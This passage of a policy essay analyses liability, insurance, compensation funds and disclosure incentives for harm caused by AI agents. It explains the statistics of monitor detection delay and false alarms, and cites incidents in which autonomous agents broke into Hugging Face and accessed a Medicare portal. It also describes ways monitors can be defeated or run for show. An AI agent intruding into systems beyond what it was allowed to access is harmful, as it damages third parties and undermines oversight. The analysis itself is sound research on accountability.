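The United States faced a similar problem with nuclear power. Under the Price-Anderson Act, each plant's operator now buys $500 million of private insurance coverage per site. If an accident costs more, the operators of all the country's reactors contribute up to roughly $160 million per reactor. Beyond that, Congress has to decide how to compensate the victims. Sharing the cost gives each operator a financial reason to care how safely the others run their plants.

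CSIS wants Congress to prepare a version for AI. The AIUC report suggests private cover of about $500 million, followed by an industry pool in the low tens of billions. Government money would come last, so that developers and insurers would still bear heavy losses from an accident.

The trigger for payment is harder to define for AI than for a nuclear accident, because reactors are at known sites. CSIS proposes that the law specify which kinds of model failure qualify, the minimum total loss and the official who certifies them. Under the separate US scheme for terrorism insurance, the Treasury secretary certifies acts of terrorism. Vague wording can delay payment for years. After the NotPetya cyberattack of 2017, the drug company Merck and its insurers disputed whether an exclusion for acts of war applied to $1.4 billion in losses, and they did not settle until January 2024.

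After an AI failure, someone would have to add up losses across thousands of companies and trace them to one model. A threshold set for national catastrophes would also exclude the Hugging Face and Services Australia cases.

### A fund for smaller victims

The American fund for oil spills is a better model for victims like these. Congress opened it to claims after the *Exxon Valdez* tanker spill of 1989 and has financed it largely through a tax on oil. A victim normally asks the polluter for compensation first. If the polluter refuses, or hasn't settled within 90 days, the victim can apply to the fund, which then tries to recover the money from the polluter. The fund can also pay when nobody knows whose oil it was. Fishermen can claim lost earnings from a spill even if it damaged nothing they own. A similar rule would help the many victims of AI agents whose losses are only financial.

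An AI fund could use the same triggers. Hugging Face could have applied to the fund from 19 October if it had sent OpenAI a claim for its losses on 21 July. A victim who couldn't identify the developer would not have to wait. Developers could finance the fund through a levy, and the fund would pursue whoever was responsible.

The main difficulty would be proving that an AI agent was involved. Oil on a beach is easy to recognise, but an agent's break-in can look like a human hacker's, and victims of ordinary hacking would have an incentive to blame AI. The fund could require a national cybersecurity agency to find that an agent was probably responsible. Hugging Face had already described the intruder as an autonomous agent before anyone knew the agents were OpenAI's, so its records might have met that test.

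The oil-spill law also limits what most polluters must pay, but a polluter loses that protection if it was grossly negligent or knowingly failed to report the spill as the law requires. Under a similar rule with a short reporting deadline, OpenAI could have lost any limit on its liability by saying nothing about the Medicare portal for 29 days.

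## How liability changes the speed of detection and disclosure

A company that has to pay for an incident has a reason to detect the next one sooner. It may also have a reason not to search for old incidents or to keep quiet about what it finds. These effects depend partly on statistics, because even the best monitor needs time to tell misbehaviour from chance.

### Why no monitor is instant

One odd action rarely proves that something is wrong, so a monitor usually has to see several. In *Real-Time Detection and Repair of LLM Agent Failures*, Dubey (2026) tested monitors that learn what healthy runs look like and raise an alarm when a run departs from the pattern. One test used 771 failed runs that other researchers had collected. The main monitor caught about half of the failures in which the agent kept working for at least nine steps after going wrong, but none of the 61% in which the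 run ended within three steps of going wrong.

A more sensitive monitor reacts sooner but raises more false alarms. *The Silent Cost of Conversation History in LLM Reasoning* (2026) compares two rules for detecting drift in long conversations. One caught 6 of 18 drifting conversations with one AI model and 1 of 18 with another. The other, simpler rule caught 11 and 16, but it also raised false alarms in 6 and 3 of the 12 conversations where nothing had changed. Behaviour can also change for innocent reasons, and *Sequential statistical inference for Large Language Models* (2026) mentions new users, different prompts and model updates.

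In 1954 the statistician E. S. Page proposed the cumulative sum test, or CUSUM, for this problem. Suppose the marketplace's monitor checks whether each refund has a matching return record. Normally 20% of refunds lack one because the parcel is still in the post, but during an error 80% do. A missing record is therefore four times as likely during an error as it is normally, and a matching record is a quarter as likely.

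The test takes the natural logarithm of these ratios, so a missing record adds about 1.4 to a running score and a matching record subtracts about 1.4. The score cannot fall below zero, and in this example the alarm sounds when it reaches 5.

| Refund | Return record? | Score |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Yes | 0 |
| 2 | No | 1.4 |
| 3 | Yes | 0 |
| 4 (error starts) | No | 1.4 |
| 5 | No | 2.8 |
| 6 | Yes | 1.4 |
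| 7 | No | 2.8 |
| 8 | No | 4.2 |
| 9 | No | 5.6 (alarm) |

The alarm sounds on the sixth refund of the error. A threshold of 4 would have saved one refund, but a threshold of 1 would have caused a false alarm at refund 2. The reset matters because a long healthy period would otherwise leave a large negative score, which an error would have to cancel out before the alarm could sound. In symbols, the score after action *t* is

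*S*ₜ = max(0, *S*ₜ₋₁ + ln(*p*₁/*p*₀))

where *p*₁ is the probability of the latest observation during an error and *p*₀ is its probability in normal times.

During an error, the score rises by an average of *D* per action. *D* is the information that each action provides, which *Sequential (Quickest) Change Detection* (2021) calls the Kullback–Leibler divergence. In the example, *D* is about 0.83.

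Gary Lorden worked out in 1971 how fast such a test can be. *Beyond boundaries* (2024), a survey of his work, explains that he measured false alarms by the average time until the monitor raises one when nothing is wrong. If that time is *G* actions and *G* is large, the shortest possible delay is roughly ln(*G*)/*D*, because the alarm needs about ln(*G*) units of evidence and each action supplies *D* of them. Page's test comes close to this minimum.

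The delay is about 8 refunds if the marketplace accepts one false alarm per 1,000 refunds, and about 17 if it accepts only one per million. Making false alarms a thousand times rarer only roughly doubles the delay, and halving *D* has the same effect, so better evidence usually helps more than a more sensitive alarm.

### How close a real detector gets

*Quickest Detection of Hallucination Onset* (Itkin, June 2026) applied this theory to hallucinations, the false or unsupported statements that language models produce. The study used 2,700 AI-written answers, and human readers judged that 943 of them contained a hallucination. Each detector processed an answer one token (a word or part of a word) at a time and was meant to raise an alarm soon after the first hallucination began.

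Itkin set the detectors to give one false alarm per 100 tokens on average. That is a high rate, since the answers are about 120 tokens long and even a completely accurate one would set off about one false alarm. *D* was about 3.5 per token, so the shortest possible delay was about 1.3 tokens.

The best detectors, which used a neural network, took 11 to 13 tokens on average to catch a hallucination, and a simple linear detector took 31. These averages cover only the hallucinations the detectors caught, which were fewer than a third. Counting each miss as a delay until the end of the answer raises the average delay to between 56 and 66 tokens.

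The fastest detector's score captured less than a quarter of the available information. Adjusting its confidence didn't help, nor did having the model answer five more times and checking for contradictions. When Itkin halved the false alarm rate, the delay in flagging the hallucinations that were caught grew by only about two tokens. The results come from one collection of short answers, so a monitor for agents could do much better or worse. But they suggest that a company can change its alarm threshold in a minute, while raising *D* takes research that may fail.

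### A firm that pays part of the harm

A simple model with invented numbers illustrates how liability affects these two choices. Misbehaviour starts with probability *r* at each action and then does *h* dollars of harm per action until the alarm stops the agent. Each false alarm costs the firm *c* in interrupted work. The firm pays a share *s* of the harm, and outsiders bear the rest. The firm's average cost per action is

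*c*/*G* + *s r h* ln(*G*)/*D*

The first part is the cost of false alarms and the second is the firm's share of the harm done before the alarm. A higher *G* reduces the first and increases the second. The total is lowest when

*G* = *cD*/(*s r h*)

Suppose a false alarm costs $200, *D* is 0.1, misbehaviour starts once in 100,000 actions, and each harmful action costs $500. The table gives the result for a firm that pays for all the harm and for one that pays for a tenth of it. Dollar figures in the table are per 100,000 actions.

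| | Firm pays all the harm | Firm pays a tenth |
|---|---|---|
| Actions between false alarms | 4,000 | 40,000 |
| Delay before the alarm | 83 actions | 106 actions |
| Total harm | $41,500 | $53,000 |
| Cost to the firm | $46,500 | $5,800 |
| What the firm saves if *D* doubles | $21,500 | $2,700 |

Cutting the firm's share of the harm by 90% lengthens the delay by only 28%, or 23 actions. The firm with the smaller share tolerates a tenth as many false alarms, but the delay grows only logarithmically as that tolerance falls.

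The share matters much more when the firm decides whether to invest in a better monitor. If a monitor with twice the *D* costs $10,000 per 100,000 actions, the fully liable firm buys it, which cuts its delay to 45 actions and the harm to $22,500. The other firm keeps the old monitor, with a delay of 106 actions and harm of $53,000.

Staffing follows the same pattern. In the earlier marketplace example, trained staff cost $3,000 a year and prevented $4,000 of losses. A marketplace that paid a tenth of the losses would save only $400 by hiring them, so it would not hire them.

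A firm that is fully liable by law may still pay for only a tenth of the harm it causes, either because it can't afford the rest or because only one victim in ten finds out who caused the loss. Keeping quiet about incidents reduces what the firm pays, so it also weakens the firm's reasons to detect them.

The model optimistically assumes that the monitor catches every incident in about the shortest possible time. With a poorer monitor, delays would probably grow faster than in the model as false alarms become rarer, and the liability share would then affect the threshold more than it does here.

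### Comparing the rules

| Rule | Developer | Deployer | Outsider |
|---|---|---|---|
| No liability | Improves its monitor only to protect its own systems and reputation | Avoids false alarms and tolerates delay | Bears the loss, so watches as closely as it can |
| Negligence | Provides the monitor a court would expect, but not a better one | Answers alarms, because an ignored alarm is easy to prove | Bears the loss that even careful companies cause |
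| Strict liability for the developer | Gains from every improvement in detection | Has little reason to help unless the developer can recover money from it | Recovers its loss, so has less reason to watch |
| Easy reversal | Has less reason to prevent errors that others will undo | Has less reason to watch the agent | Recovers what someone can undo, but not reliance losses or leaked secrets |

A negligence rule can lead a firm to set the right alarm threshold. Suppose a court balances costs and benefits, as Judge Hand's formula requires, and sets the standard at one false alarm per 4,000 actions. A firm that complies pays $5,000 for false alarms and nothing for the harm. Doubling *D* would save it at most $5,000, compared with $21,500 under strict liability. The court could require a better monitor if one were on sale, but it is unlikely to find a firm negligent for failing to invent one.

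If easy reversal cuts the harm from $500 to $50 per action, a fully liable firm will let its delay grow to 106 actions, which is sensible because each action does less damage. But the firm will make the same choice if reversal only shifts the other $450 to a bank or a shop, even though the total harm is as large as before. The firm should therefore pay what it costs others to undo its agent's errors.

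Reversal works best before anyone outside has relied on the agent's work. When Dubey's monitor flagged a run, the system returned the agent to the last step where it had gathered facts and let it try again before answering. This repaired 45% of the failures, while simply rerunning the agent repaired 16%.

The developer and the deployer both affect how well a monitor works. *Bistable by Construction* (Modgil, 2026) replayed 20 recorded runs of a coding agent with a score that rose after each error and halved every 150 seconds. With one second between actions, the score reached the alarm level in 19 runs and stayed there almost continuously in 18 of them. With 60 seconds between actions, it never reached that level. A deployer that slows the agent by having a person approve each action could therefore unknowingly prevent such a monitor from raising an alarm. A version of Page's test that counted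 actions instead of seconds behaved the same at every speed.

Changing the model can disrupt a monitor. When Dubey set up a monitor for one model and used it on another, it raised false alarms in 75% of healthy runs. It worked well again after Dubey recalibrated it. A deployer who doesn't pay for harm has little reason to report such changes or pay for recalibration, and a developer who doesn't pay for harm has little reason to build a monitor that copes with them.

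### When the deployer should pay

*Mitigating Generative AI Hallucinations* (De Chiara, Manna and Singh, 2026) uses a mathematical model to study whether an AI system's developer or the expert using it should be liable. The expert, such as a doctor, asks the system whether to go ahead with something risky. The answer is either reliable or no better than a coin toss. The expert can pay to check it, with some chance of catching an unreliable answer. The developer can spend money to make the system more reliable, but buyers can't see whether it has.

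If the expert is liable for harm to others, they check whenever checking is worthwhile. But the developer spends nothing on reliability, because it doesn't pay for the harm and can't charge more for an improvement that buyers can't see. If the developer is liable, it has a reason to invest in reliability, but the expert may follow the system's advice without checking. With no liability, both problems occur.

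De Chiara and colleagues conclude that making the expert liable can be better than making the developer liable only if it leads the expert to check. Once the system is reliable enough, making the developer liable is always better. In one of their numerical examples, expert liability is better when the system is reliable roughly 14% to 65% of the time.

This suggests a company whose staff can review each payment before it leaves should bear at least some of the loss from a bad payment. A company whose agent takes hundreds of actions a minute can't check them, so the developer should pay. Darapaneni and colleagues complain that current law often does the opposite, holding liable the person who approves the last step but not the designer of the memory or search system that caused the error.

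De Chiara and colleagues find that a compromise that excuses deployers if they prove they checked leads to too much checking, some of it only to shift the blame. Under this rule, if the system is so reliable that nobody checks it, the developer never pays and has no reason to improve it further.

The case for developer liability depends on deployers being unable to judge the quality of the system they buy. If they could see how reliable it was, making them liable would give both sides the right incentives. Independent tests of monitors' delays and catch rates would therefore strengthen the argument for deployer liability. In the model, both sides can also pay in full, but many small deployers can't.

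### Reasons not to look

The American brewer Coors reviewed its Colorado operations and discovered that spilled beer was producing illegal ethanol emissions. When Coors disclosed this, the state sought more than $1 million in fines for violations it would never have found on its own. *Environmental Self-Auditing* (Pfaff and Sanchirico, 2000) uses the case to explain why companies are reluctant to investigate themselves. An investigation produces documents and witnesses, which makes the authorities more likely to discover any problem the company doesn't fix.

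AI companies also have to choose whether to review their old logs for harm. OpenAI found the Medicare access only by reviewing its past runs. A company that skipped such a review would save money but might never learn whom it had harmed.

Pfaff and Sanchirico show that ordinary strict liability and negligence both lead to too little investigation. Suppose an agent's break-in caused $1 million of harm, and the authorities have a 30% chance of discovering it if the company has searched its logs and a 15% chance if it hasn't. The table compares two penalties, leaving out the cost of the search.

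| Penalty | Doesn't look | Looks and stays silent | Looks and tells |
|---|---|---|---|
| $3.33 million in every case | $500,000 on average | $1 million on average | $3.33 million |
| $6.67 million if caught, $1 million if it tells | $1 million on average | $2 million on average | $1 million |

Under the flat penalty, the company is best off not looking for harm. Under the second rule, it can't save money by remaining ignorant, and once it has found harm, disclosing it costs less than staying silent. Looking also saves the company money if it can then limit the damage, because if it acts early enough to keep the harm to $400,000, it owes only that amount.

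Another of their proposals is to fine a company more for harm it would have repaired if it had looked. This punishes ignorance directly, so it would fit the case of an AI company that never reads its logs. They also suggest basing the fine on how the authorities discovered the violation. A company whose own investigation produced the incriminating document would pay less than a company with no such document. Negligence law tends to work the other way, since recorded alarms help the claimant.

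It is hard to tell a real search for wrongdoing from one done for show. *Controlling Corporate Misconduct* (Arlen and Kraakman, 1997) compares strict liability for employees' wrongs with rules that reduce a company's liability if it has a compliance programme or reports wrongdoing. According to Pfaff and Sanchirico, that paper concentrates on the practical problems of tying fines to how hard a company searched. An AI company could search for show by buying an expensive monitor and setting its threshold so high that it almost never raises an alarm.

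By 2000, 21 American states had passed laws that let companies keep their self-audits out of evidence. These laws remove one reason for companies not to audit themselves. But a similar law for AI incidents would hide the logs that victims need to prove their claims, so a lower fine seems a better reward for self-auditing.

### Reasons to tell

A company that already knows about an incident only has to decide whether to report it. *Optimal Law Enforcement with Self-Reporting of Behavior* (Kaplow and Shavell, 1994) proposes charging violators who report themselves the same as, or slightly less than, what they could expect to pay by staying silent. If the fine is $5 million and the chance of discovery is 10%, silence costs $500,000 on average, so a violator who reports should pay just under that. Breaking the rule remains about as expensive as before, and the authorities spend less on investigations.

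The discount should shrink as evidence accumulates. If investigators already have a 60% chance of proving the case, the company should pay about $3 million. The shrinking discount gives the company a reason to report before the victim has any clues, which is when a warning is most useful.

Kaplow and Shavell think the discounts offered for self-reporting are often too small in practice, and add that some people underestimate the risk of punishment or know that they are unlikely to be discovered. Services Australia learned of the Medicare access only from OpenAI's email, so a less forthcoming company might have expected to avoid discovery by saying nothing.

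The discount should reduce the fine, not the victim's compensation. Suppose a company will owe $2 million in damages if it tells its victim, but has only a 5% chance of being discovered if it keeps quiet. For silence to cost at least as much on average, the company must owe $40 million if discovered, so the fine has to be $38 million on top of the damages. Random audits that raised the chance of discovery to 25% would cut the necessary fine to $6 million. This fine penalizes concealment, unlike the punitive damages Weil proposes for near misses.

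Disclosure also leads to repair. Innes (1999), in *Remediation and self-reporting in optimal law enforcement*, finds that polluters who report themselves always do any clean-up that is worth doing, while those who stay silent clean up only if caught. The argument for disclosure is even stronger for AI incidents, because the company at fault often can't repair the harm alone. For example, only Services Australia could fix the flaw in its server, and it couldn't start until it knew about the flaw.

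Under a 1995 policy, the US Environmental Protection Agency waived the part of a fine that reflects the seriousness of the violation if a company found the problem through systematic checks, disclosed it within 10 days and corrected it within 60. The company also had to cooperate and prevent a repeat, and the policy excluded violations that caused serious harm. OpenAI's notice to Hugging Face would have met the 10-day deadline, but its notice to Services Australia, which took at least 29 days, would not have.

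A discount for reporting can also encourage incomplete reports. Pfaff and Sanchirico warn that a company might admit to lesser harms, hoping the authorities won't look for worse ones. Nothing in the record suggests that OpenAI's false reassurance to Services Australia about credentials was deliberate. Even so, a company should keep its discount only if it corrects such errors as soon as it finds them.

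Heavy penalties for silence could also produce too many warnings. In the model of the fully liable firm, the monitor raises 25 false alarms for every real incident. If the firm notified outsiders at each alarm, 25 of every 26 warnings would be wrong and people would soon ignore them. The duty to notify should therefore begin once triage shows that an incident is likely. Triage should have a short time limit so that a firm can't delay notice by leaving an alarm unexamined.
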